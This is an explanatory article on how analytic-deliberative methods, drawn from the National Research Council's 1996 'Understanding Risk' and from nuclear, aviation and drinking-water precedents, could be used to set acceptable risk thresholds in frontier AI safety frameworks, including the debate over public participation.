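# Analytic-deliberative methods for setting acceptable risk thresholds for frontier AI

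## Acceptable risk and the thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Analytic-deliberative methods are ways of making decisions about risk in which technical analysis and discussion among the people concerned inform each other over repeated rounds. The US National Research Council set out the idea in a 1996 report, and most experience with it since then comes from environmental and nuclear disputes. Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, raises the similar question of how much risk of serious harm a society should accept for the technology's benefits. Risk specialists call the answer an acceptable risk. At present, the companies that build the models decide most of what counts as acceptable, in policies that they write and can revise.

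### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI safety. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches set levels. The central commitment in the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme case, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

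A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, above which a developer must add safeguards, investigate further or stop. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports fixing levels in advance because defences against biological or cyber attack can take a long time to prepare, and because a company's decisions become ad hoc without preset levels. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that a company with a finished model also has strong incentives to conclude, in hindsight, that the model's risk is acceptable.

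The signatories promised much less about who chooses the level. They committed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they decided. They also committed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the framework. A company could meet this last commitment by stating that it consulted nobody. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that in these older industries government agencies commonly define the acceptable level, while companies have to show that their products meet it.

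### Four kinds of limit

Companies and lawmakers state their limits in different units, some much further from the actual harm than others. The crudest unit, used in compute thresholds, is the amount of computing that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing systemic risk, and requires their providers to do extra testing and reporting. Officials can measure training compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky models with less computing, and some very large models may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would use it as a first filter at best.

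A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, which serves as a proxy for risk. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Companies use this type most because testers can give a model tasks and see which ones it completes. But risk also depends a good deal on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

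A risk threshold directly specifies the likelihood and severity of a harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y blank, and choosing those values is the difficult part. The term is not always used this way. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, used "risk thresholds" for levels that described capabilities.

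The fourth kind, the red line, is in its strict sense a flat prohibition, whereas a developer whose model passes a capability threshold may go ahead after adding adequate safeguards. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* gives the example of an AI system that improves itself without human authorisation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, asked governments for an international agreement on such limits. Agreeing on where to draw them is harder. The proposals in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) came out of discussions in Athens, where they won notable support but no full consensus.

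### From a level of harm to a level of capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to connect the two middle types. Somebody first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model that lays out each step from an AI model's capability to harm, with estimates for each step. They use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without safeguards, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on tests for it.

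*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or estimates any risks. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies were starting at a later stage. The companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly left out how likely that harm was. As a result, one company's limits for biology and for cyberattacks might unintentionally correspond to very different amounts of expected harm. Measuring both in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal any mismatch.

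Yet the same researchers do not want decisions to rest on risk thresholds alone. Past incidents supply little data, so the estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. They also require both companies' knowledge of their models and governments' intelligence about would-be attackers. And if a high estimate can block a model's release, the company has an incentive to produce a low one. One remedy the researchers suggest is to divide the steps of a risk scenario among separate assessors, so that the person who estimates how easily an attacker could acquire a biological agent does not also estimate the chance that the agent is released.

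Under Koessler and colleagues' scheme, a company might therefore learn that the risk at a capability threshold is higher than its risk threshold, and still leave the capability threshold unchanged because the capability brings large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. That latitude is reasonable given how unreliable the estimates are, but somebody has to judge when a benefit is large enough to justify exceeding the risk threshold. They think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set risk thresholds, since the harms would fall mostly on people outside the company.

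Even an exact number means little until its scope is defined. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed barely changed, although the new limit is more than three times each of the old ones. An AI threshold also depends on the period it covers. A limit on harm within twelve months would suit a company's planning cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If the threshold concerns the *increase* in risk that a model causes, the company must also choose a baseline. If that baseline includes rival companies' models, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

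### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the objective equally among them gives 10^-9 each. The division is an engineering step, although the count of 100 is an assumption. The objective itself is a choice about how safe flying ought to be, which engineering cannot determine.

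Britain developed its risk figures for nuclear power more publicly. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry. HSE started from the highest yearly risk of death that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted, about 1 in 1,000. It judged that the limit for a member of the public living near a plant should be at least ten times stricter. It then looked for a level of risk too low to change how people behave.

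| Yearly risk of death | Everyday risk of about that size | Use in the British scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in high-risk jobs in industries such as mining | Upper limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Death in a traffic accident | Upper limit for the public, from any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accident at work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations |
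| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home | Broadly acceptable |

The limit in the third row was reached through argument. Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptability. HSE declined to impose that on all industry and kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit, but it adopted Barnes's figure for new nuclear stations because it thought operators could achieve it there.

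HSE called risks between the ceiling and the broadly acceptable level "tolerable", which it distinguished from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit, but they expect somebody to keep it under control and want it lower if possible. Operators in this band must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since taken over nuclear safety regulation. Its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) keeps the three bands but uses them to guide where inspectors focus most, and the legal duty to reduce risk applies at every level. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, promised to define only a ceiling, with no similar duty to keep reducing risk below it.

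ONR does not apply the British numbers to security, which is a reason for caution about using them for AI. In its view, the numerical estimates that work for many accidents do not work for an intelligent adversary who acts deliberately and to a plan, so its inspectors rely on qualitative judgement for sabotage and theft. Many of the dangers that AI companies test for, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, involve such adversaries.

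### Why "acceptable" is partly a value judgement

Experts who agreed on every probability could still disagree about the limit, most obviously because they must weigh harms against benefits of a different kind. Maritime regulators got around this by calculating aviation's benefit per death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a scientific advance may matter a great deal without adding to anyone's revenue.

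The cost of safeguards is a second source of disagreement. British law requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be in "gross disproportion" to the gain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has no formula for "gross". For high risks, it starts from a cost ten times the benefit, a figure from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, and then judges case by case.

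Thresholds also depend on the regulator's attitude to uncertainty. A regulator who fears missing a real danger more than blocking a harmless product will set a larger safety margin, which is the distance between the threshold and the level thought dangerous. Some regulators also treat large accidents as worse than the sum of their deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident with 10 deaths a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, but one with 100 deaths only 1 in 10 million. The larger accident must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas a regulator who counted only expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely. Such differences help explain why, across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion.

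Finally, the people who bear a risk may not be the ones who benefit from it. HSE's example was a dam, which endangers the people living near it and supplies people further away. A decision can also shift risk onto a later generation. Averaging risk over the whole population hides both problems. With AI the mismatch could be greater, because a company in one country can release a model whose misuse kills people in another, who had no say in the release and may have benefited little.

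### Calculation, preferences and deliberation

Experts can set a risk threshold by adding up harms, benefits and the costs of safeguards, then choosing the limit with the best balance. A major advantage of this method is that others can check the calculation. However, it still depends on value judgements, such as the monetary value the analyst assigns to a life or the weight given to future people, and readers of the result may never notice them. According to Koessler and colleagues, few regulators have done the full calculation. Most seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries.

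The alternative is to base thresholds on people's own preferences. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, argued in 1969 for inferring these from the risks people already run and the benefits they get in return. HSE's comparisons with mining and road traffic take a similar approach. But people may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or have no other job to go to. HSE itself warned that people can view the same probability differently, and that they demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, a group of psychologists and decision researchers, studied stated preferences, asking people directly how safe various activities should be. This avoids assuming that people consent to the risks they habitually run, but it collects quick answers to hard questions. For frontier AI there is barely any record of behaviour, and a person asked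 in a survey to choose between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million has little basis for an answer.

Deliberation means that people weigh reasons and values together before a decision, with time to hear evidence and answer one another. HSE supported this in principle. It wrote that final judgements about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone", since other people have to bear the risks, and that a society can settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. It also recorded many experts' objections that the numbers are too uncertain and difficult for most people to grasp, and that discussing them in public stirs up opposition to things that had not bothered anyone. Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own body, accepts part of the case for wider discussion. Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025)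 lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the problems its members are still working on, and calls for "inclusive public discourse" to settle them.

People cannot work out how likely a pathogen release is through discussion alone, and the experts' objection is strongest where participants have to guess at such probabilities. In 1996 the National Research Council proposed to stop treating analysis and deliberation as rivals and to use each to correct the other.

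## The analytic-deliberative model and the arguments about it

The 1996 proposal revised advice that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had given in 1983. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book, a Council committee told regulators to keep the study of a risk separate from the decision about what to do with it. The study, called risk assessment, had four steps, which the Council later restated in *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*. Analysts first ask whether a substance can cause an illness. Second, they estimate how much more common the illness becomes as the dose rises. Third, they estimate how large a dose people actually receive. Finally, in risk characterization, they combine the two estimates into an expected amount of illness. Officials then weigh that amount against costs,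 law and politics, a stage called risk management.

The separation was meant to protect risk assessments from officials' policy preferences, a sensible aim that the Council explained in *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). Where the science has gaps, an assessor must choose among several plausible assumptions, and an official who already wants to ban a chemical, or to leave it alone, could push the assessor towards the convenient one. The Red Book recommended a written policy on such assumptions, with exceptions where the science justified them. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the scheme and, by its own account, kept to the scheme's principles.

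### Why a summary at the end came too late

*Understanding Risk* (1996) began with a narrow task. Its sponsors, six federal departments and agencies and two industry bodies, thought that the handling of risk often failed when officials translated a finished assessment for the people who had to use it. The 17-member committee, with Harvey Fineberg of Harvard's public health school as chair and Paul Stern as study director, came to think that translation was the smaller part of the problem, because an assessment that answered the wrong question would disappoint its readers however clearly it was summarised.

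One reason was that regulators' work had changed. The committee recalled in its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, that before the 1970s Congress had usually defined the problem in legislation. An agency only had to establish a fact, such as whether a chemical caused cancer, and its decision followed more or less automatically. By the 1990s agencies also had to deal with damage to ecosystems and with local waste sites, and no law specified which outcomes counted in those cases.

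EPA's reassessment of dioxin's health risks shows what could go wrong. It cost $6 million and ended in 1994 with a 2,000-page document and a 96-page characterization, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. One form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known if cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which was the working assumption, though the same data make it much less dangerous under another assumption. The reassessment did not settle that dispute. But the committee's main complaint was that a settled answer would not have helped much either, because officials must get "the right science" as well as get the science right. They were likely to use the answer for decisions such as whether to permit an incinerator, where dioxin is one of many pollutants and cancer one of many harms. Neighbours might care more about property values, or about the fairness of adding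 another plant to a district that already had several.

The proposed store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, was a costlier example. The government spent billions of dollars estimating how much radioactive material might leak from it. Many Nevadans wanted to know why the country needed a permanent store then, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered surface storage safe well into the next century, and why it should go to a state with no nuclear power stations. Better leakage estimates could not answer either question. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it carefully measured how much its model helps a novice make a pathogen, while the people worried about the model disputed whether the company should be building it at all.

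The committee therefore redefined risk characterization. The Red Book had treated it as the last calculation in an assessment. *Understanding Risk* made it an account of a hazardous situation, written for everyone with a part in the decision, and held that the need for this account should shape the research from the start. The committee still thought it useful to distinguish understanding a risk from acting on it, partly to protect scientists from political pressure, but it objected to a rigid division. It could cite the Red Book, which had warned in 1983 that strict separation might cause delays and leave assessors and regulators with different agendas.

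### The process step by step

The first step is diagnosis, in which an organisation works out what sort of decision it faces. *Implementing the New Approach* lists what to examine: the hazard and the state of knowledge about it, the law, the purpose of the decision, the people affected and their likely reactions, the time and money available, and the organisation's own needs. Staff then draft a provisional plan and discuss it internally. Signs of likely controversy include a clear split between those who gain and those who do not, low trust in the organisation, and a hazard that people dread and cannot avoid. At least the last would apply to an AI threshold for help with biological weapons.

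The diagnosis also determines how much effort the decision deserves. A national waste store is unique and affects many people, so it calls for extensive analysis and wide participation throughout. Permits for small discharges number in the thousands each year, too many to debate each one at length. The committee suggested deliberating broadly about a routine procedure for these permits, applying it quickly, allowing appeals, and reviewing the procedure from time to time. AI thresholds could work similarly, with broad deliberation about the threshold and the tests for it, which a developer would then apply to each new model without reopening the debate.

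*Problem formulation.* The participants next settle what the problem is, and their choice favours some solutions over others. They might say that a town has too much waste, too little recycling or too few places to put the waste, and hauliers will tend to favour the last description. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes a Californian dispute over the Mediterranean fruit fly, a crop pest. State officials assumed that the flies had newly arrived on infested fruit and that spraying insecticide would eliminate them, so the risk analysis concentrated on residents' exposure to the spray. Critics held that the flies were already breeding in the state. If they were right, spraying would fail, and analysts should have been comparing it with biological control. More precise exposure figures would not have helped to settle the dispute.

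*Options and outcomes.* The participants then choose which actions to compare and which harms to study. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power but left out slower growth in demand, which some people preferred to both. Leaving out harms causes similar problems. In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor industrial city that already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, state officials proposed to estimate the extra health risk from one more plant. Residents objected that this was the wrong quantity to estimate because other pollution might already have damaged their health, and EPA's regional office agreed to assess the city's pollution as a whole.

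*Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* uses an invented example to show what each activity contributes. A state considers requiring owners of wells with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, to install removal equipment before selling their property. Analysts can quickly check whether the affected wells are concentrated in poor areas, and drop that concern if they are not. At a public meeting, farmers may ask about harm to their animals, which nobody had planned to study. The agency then uses both the analysts' findings and the farmers' questions to choose what to study in depth.

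*Gathering and interpreting information.* Experts do most of this work, but they rely on assumptions that other people can check. Farm workers know how crews actually apply a pesticide, and plant operators and miners know what happens where they work. Scientists also need to discuss what their results mean, because some conventions carry a value judgement. In the standard statistical test, researchers presume that an activity has no effect until the data show otherwise. The committee pointed out that this puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict the activity. Testers of AI models also choose where to put the burden of proof when they decide whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass.

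Somebody then has to synthesise the material, though not necessarily in a single document. The committee described a method that the German sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues had used in Western Europe. Staff interview the organised groups and list every outcome that any of them cares about. In a group Delphi, experts then estimate how each option would affect each outcome, first answering individually, then discussing the answers and answering again. Finally, panels of citizens, chosen at random or as a representative sample, question the experts in person or watch them on video, and recommend a decision. The panels do not have to agree on the state of the science, but their members see the experts disagree and can keep asking questions until they are satisfied.

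The committee summed up the relation as "deliberation frames analysis, and analysis informs deliberation." Any step can send people back to an earlier one. A discussion may produce a new option that analysts have to study, or a study may reveal a harm that changes the problem.

### Seven principles and five criteria

The committee ended with seven principles, set out in *Principles for Risk Characterization*. In brief, they are:

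1. Let the decision determine what the risk characterization covers.
2. Consider every kind of harm that matters to the people concerned, including social, economic, ecological and ethical harm.
3. Combine sound analysis with deliberation, and involve officials, specialists and the affected parties at each step.
4. Diagnose the situation first, provisionally, and fit the effort to it.
5. Formulate the problem early and openly, with the parties represented.
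6. Let analysis and deliberation correct each other repeatedly.
7. Build an organisation that has the staff and skills to do this and learns from its own record.

It also offered five criteria for judging the result.

| Criterion | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Getting the science right | Data, methods and assumptions meet high scientific standards, and analysts treat uncertainty honestly |
| Getting the right science | The analysis deals with the concerns that matter most to the decision |
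| Getting the right participation | The process is broad enough to bring in the important information and viewpoints |
| Getting the participation right | The parties are satisfied that officials consulted them adequately and that they could change how people understood the problem |
| A sound synthesis | The final account is accurate and balanced about knowledge, uncertainty and disagreement, and the parties feel adequately informed |

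Scientists can judge the first criterion by their usual standards, but the fourth depends largely on how the participants feel, and people can be content with a process that misled them. This is a good reason to insist, as the committee does, that each criterion is necessary and none is sufficient.

All five apply to the account of the risk, not to the decision that follows. The committee called risk characterization "a prelude to decision making" and warned that officials might ignore a good characterization. For AI thresholds, the process could help a company or regulator better understand what it would be accepting at each possible limit, but somebody with the authority to choose a limit would still have to do so.

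### Who takes part, and when to stop

The committee wanted three kinds of participants: officials with the power to decide, analysts, and the interested and affected parties. It put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to leave these parties out of a step. In *Deliberation* it offered questions for identifying them, such as who has useful information, who may suffer harm without knowing it, and who would be reasonably angry to be left out. Participants may represent others, and must do so for children and future generations, who cannot attend. Some groups will need money for travel or for their own technical advisers. The committee did not think direct participation was always necessary. For example, experts from the organisations involved investigate US air accidents without formal public input, and the public has largely accepted their work, although one or two embarrassing decisions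 could end that acceptance.

The committee acknowledged that selecting participants is harder for standards that apply to many future cases. The makers of a chemical will notice that an agency is reviewing it and send somebody, but community groups and the general public often will not, because no particular plant or neighbourhood is at stake yet. AI thresholds are an extreme case, since almost anybody could be a victim of a pandemic or a large cyberattack, but few people have reason to think of themselves as a party to the decision. An organiser who let anyone take part would hear mostly from the industry and its committed critics.

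The organisation in charge decides when to close each step, and it can reopen one later. The committee gave two reasons to wait, which are that some parties have not yet had a fair hearing or that relevant information has yet to come out. Participants will often still disagree when a step closes, so they can agree beforehand on rules for deciding, such as a majority vote after a fixed period of discussion, a veto for each member, or a "half veto" in which any two members together can block a decision. An agency can also set a deadline or a budget, which participants tend to resent less if they accepted it at the start. Such rules matter because some people benefit from delay and will keep asking for more study. The committee noted that regulators also do this when they would rather not decide.

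### Public comment, consensus and cost-benefit analysis

The process differs from the public consultation that US agencies already carried out, though the two are easy to confuse. Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* distinguishes three practices by the direction in which information flows. In public communication it goes from the sponsor to the public, in consultation from the public to the sponsor, and in participation both ways. A comment period on a draft rule is consultation. Commenters can object to the number in the draft, but by then others have usually chosen what the number measures. The committee's process requires exchange in both directions and begins before the agency has a proposal to defend. Experts take part in the same discussions as everyone else.

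The process also does not depend on consensus. The committee expected participants to have conflicting interests and thought a discussion could succeed by showing what they disagreed about. Another study might help if two people disagree over a limit because they read the data differently, but it will not help if they disagree because they value the outcomes differently. The committee warned against "false consensus", where a group rushes to agree on a recommendation before it has agreed on the problem.

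Cost-benefit analysis, which converts outcomes into one unit, usually money, can be useful within the process but cannot replace it. The committee's examples show why. The expected number of cancer cases is 0.3 whether one person faces a 30 per cent lifetime risk or two people each face 15 per cent. A calculation based on expected cases therefore treats the two situations as equal, but no further calculation can show whether a society should. People can decide through deliberation whether to use such an index at all and what to conclude from it. The legal scholar and economist Robert Reich raised a deeper objection, which Daniel Fiorino reported in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989). Cost-benefit analysts take people's preferences as given and add them up, so nobody gets the chance to change their mind after hearing from others.

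### Fiorino's three reasons for participation

Fiorino, a policy adviser at EPA, gave the debate its standard vocabulary. He saw a "participatory dilemma" in which people expected to influence technical decisions but institutions did not let them. He later compared five ways of involving the public, including hearings, surveys and citizens' review panels, and complained that researchers rarely evaluated such mechanisms. His three reasons for participation are substantive (better knowledge), normative (democratic right) and instrumental (greater trust). These reasons have different weak points, and Webler and Tuler (1998) pointed out in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making* that opponents of participation argue on the same three grounds.

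The argument from knowledge holds that a good decision depends on realistic assumptions and a complete list of the harms that matter. It also holds that people outside the expert community have some of this information, and that analysts will miss it unless they involve those people early. If all of these premises are true, participation improves the analysis, whether or not those people have a right to be heard.

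Critics mostly attack the second premise. In *Dealing with Risk* (1996), Margolis argued that ordinary people have to judge complicated trade-offs far outside their experience, and that when they sense danger they fall back on simple intuitions such as "better safe than sorry". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and that when the outcome is frightening enough they pay little attention to how improbable it is. He would use cost-benefit analysis as a corrective. Many scientists share these doubts, and Heather Douglas observed in *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) that experts still held public opinion on these matters in low regard.

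The committee's position answers part of this. It left the estimation of probabilities to specialists and asked the public for local facts, neglected outcomes and value judgements. A farm worker who misjudges the cancer risk of a pesticide may still know better than a toxicologist whether crews wear gloves. The committee also noted that biases distort how people perceive uncertainty even after careful analysis. But the answer is weaker where the value judgement depends on understanding small probabilities. People asked to accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe cannot leave the probability to experts, because they must judge whether it is low enough. The quality of the discussion then matters a great deal, and discussion does not always help, since groups sometimes end up with more extreme views than their members started with.

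The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also narrowed the argument from knowledge in 2002. They accepted that people without scientific qualifications can be genuine experts if long experience has taught them something the scientists don't know. But this applies only to particular groups, and it gives the public at large no claim to settle technical questions. The committee's own examples mostly fit the distinction, since its farm workers, miners and plant operators all have special experience. For AI thresholds, the equivalent people might be laboratory technicians, hospital managers or power grid engineers, who could test the assumptions in a risk model. A random sample of citizens would have much less of this knowledge, so the case for inviting them has to rest mainly on the argument about democratic right.

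That argument starts from the principle that governments need the consent of the governed. Decisions about acceptable risk are public choices, because facts alone cannot determine how to weigh a wetland against ten jobs. People can consent to such choices only if they know the reasons for them and can participate meaningfully in making them. So citizens have a right to participate, whether or not their participation improves the result.

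A defender of ordinary government would reply that citizens have already consented by electing the legislature that gave the agency its powers, and that the people who turn up at a meeting have no mandate. Fiorino's account of national policy supports the worry about who turns up, since he found that interest groups and professional participants usually stood between the public and the decision. The committee's best answer is that participants inform officials but leave the authority with them, which preserves the accountability that elections provide as long as somebody accountable makes the final choice.

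The consent of the governed is a requirement on states, so it does not directly apply to an AI company that sets its own risk threshold. To cover companies, the argument needs a further premise, that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them a say in it. Many would accept this premise, but it is stronger than the claim in *Understanding Risk* and would also apply to many ordinary businesses. Alternatively, the argument could be applied to governments, which would then have to set or approve the thresholds for citizens to exercise their right to a say.

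The practical argument for participation is that it builds trust. Conflicts over risk often arise from mistrust of the responsible agency. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair, and taking part makes it seem fairer. Participation should therefore reduce opposition, lawsuits and delay. The usual objection is that it causes delay instead. The legal scholar Jim Rossi argued in 1997 that mass participation can damage an agency's capacity to deliberate. Each new participant raises issues that staff must answer, and each issue gives those who profit from the status quo a reason to ask for more study.

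In reply, the committee wanted agencies to count costs until a decision takes effect, so that a quick analysis leading to years in court would count as slow. It advised them to measure twice and cut once. It also wanted them to reserve lengthy deliberation for the few decisions that deserve it and to have rules against stalling. The reply is plausible for disputes that would end up in court anyway. But the committee offered it only as a belief, and conceded in the same report that there was "little systematic knowledge" of what works in public participation, since agencies rarely recorded or published their results.

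Even without delay, participation may fail to build trust. The committee admitted that deliberation can harden positions and that a party can stay away to preserve its opposition. Committee member Sheila Jasanoff went further in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. She argued that science and participation together often produce discord and confusion that cannot be resolved, and that a community also needs trust for the two to work. If she is right, the instrumental argument is partly circular, because participation is supposed to create the trust that it requires. Moderately trusted agencies would then gain the most, and those with the worst reputations might gain little.

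### Whether to ask how much risk is acceptable

These critics think the committee went too far, but others thought it had not gone far enough. Webler and Tuler edited a forum on *Understanding Risk* around a critique by Carolyn Raffensperger, whom they described as a scientist working in the public interest. She regarded herself as a spokesperson for lay people affected by risk decisions. She admired the committee's proposal but thought it was tied to the wrong tool, risk assessment, which in her view leads people to estimate a harm and then decide whether to gamble on it. She also thought risk assessment copes badly with new technologies, and doubted that it could have predicted what CFC refrigerants would do to the atmosphere.

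Raffensperger preferred two other approaches. One compares all the alternatives to a proposed action, including not taking it, so that people can avoid a risk instead of managing it. The other is the precautionary principle, under which society acts against a possible serious harm before the science is certain. Some versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. She also wanted scientists to join the process as fellow learners, which she believed would improve both the science and the policy.

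Stern, replying for the committee, thought she had misread it on two points. He said that its subject was how to inform decisions, whatever the method, and that it had criticised proposals to base decisions on risk analysis or cost-benefit analysis alone. He also said it had argued at length that participation improves knowledge. *Understanding Risk* mostly supports him. The committee even quoted a critic who complained that risk analysts ask which environmental problems people can ignore instead of how to avoid exposure to hazards.

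Stern largely agreed with her larger point and made it more precise. Officials need a decision rule to act on a risk estimate, and US environmental policy used several. Under one, officials draw a line at a risk of, say, 1 in a million, then limit exposure to a fraction of that level, such as 1 in 100 million, to allow for error in the estimate. Others weigh the risk against benefits. One rule banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at any dose. Stern proposed that scientists and members of the public deliberate together about the rules themselves, including what each assumes about values and what it does in practice.

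AI policy has similar competing rules. A risk threshold resembles the first of Stern's rules, and a red line resembles the ban on additives. Existing safety frameworks already rest on the assumption that development may continue below a set level. A process that began by asking where to put the threshold would accept that assumption before anyone could discuss it. Under the committee's principle of formulating the problem with the parties present, participants would first have to consider whether a threshold is the right kind of rule for the danger in question.

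## Cases where deliberation helped settle an acceptable level

In four American disputes, people who disagreed about a risk worked through the analysis together and still had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The disputes concerned chemicals in drinking water, soil at a former uranium plant, oil tankers in Alaska and accidents at nuclear power stations. All four processes began before the National Research Council published its proposal in 1996, so none of the organisers was following it. The Council's committee did use the drinking water case as one of its main examples.

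### Chlorine by-products in drinking water

Water suppliers add chlorine to kill microbes that cause disease. In 1974 researchers in the Netherlands and the United States showed that chlorine also reacts with natural organic matter in the water to form chemicals known as disinfection by-products. Some of these cause cancer in laboratory animals. In 1979 EPA limited one group of them, the trihalomethanes, to a yearly average of 100 micrograms per litre in systems serving at least 10,000 people. Congress told the agency in 1986 to regulate many more contaminants, and a consent decree with a citizens' group required EPA to propose a new by-products rule by mid-1994.

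EPA doubted that it could justify any particular limit. Strict limits might lead suppliers to use less chlorine, which would make more people ill from microbes, or to switch to ozone or other disinfectants, whose by-products scientists knew little about. EPA explained in *Drinking Water; National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994) that it chose negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the affected groups draft a rule together before the agency proposes it, because the data were too poor to settle this trade-off.

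Contractors first interviewed more than 40 organisations and officials to find out whether a negotiation could work. EPA then appointed 18 negotiators from state and local government, water suppliers, and consumer and environmental groups. Makers of chlorine and treatment equipment also wanted seats. They knew the technology well but had a commercial interest in keeping chlorine, so they got places on a technical working group instead. EPA paid three experts to advise negotiators whose organisations had no scientists. Before the formal sessions, 23 specialists spent two days presenting the range of scientific opinion.

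The negotiators disagreed about what the problem was. EPA saw a trade-off between two risks, but some members thought suppliers could avoid much of it by removing organic matter before adding chlorine. The committee left this question open and listed what a good rule would do, such as protect vulnerable people, treat communities fairly and be affordable. It also asked for evidence on the alternative. According to the National Research Council, new data suggested that protecting rivers and reservoirs would help but not be enough. The committee ended up recommending both removing organic matter and setting numerical limits, a combination nobody had expected at the start.

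The negotiators and the technical group repeatedly gave each other more work. The National Academies' *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix to *Understanding Risk*, describes how the negotiators asked at their first session for a comparison of treatment methods. Three weeks later the technical group returned with 31 scenarios, ten of which it had already evaluated. After seeing the cost per household, the negotiators asked for the national cost, which the group said it could not calculate without better data on untreated water. The negotiators' concern for fairness required the same data, because a rule that every supplier must remove 99.99 per cent of viruses protects people unequally if one town's river contains thousands of times more viruses than another's.

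The committee dealt with the missing data by setting the limits in stages. In February 1993 it agreed in principle on first-stage limits of 80 micrograms per litre for trihalomethanes and 60 for haloacetic acids. It also drafted a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconvene some years later to negotiate a second stage. Members who wanted stricter limits worried that the others would not come back, so in March the committee added provisional second-stage limits of 40 and 30, deliberately set low to give everyone a reason to return. Delay usually benefits the side that prefers the status quo, but here the suppliers risked limits twice as strict if they stayed away.

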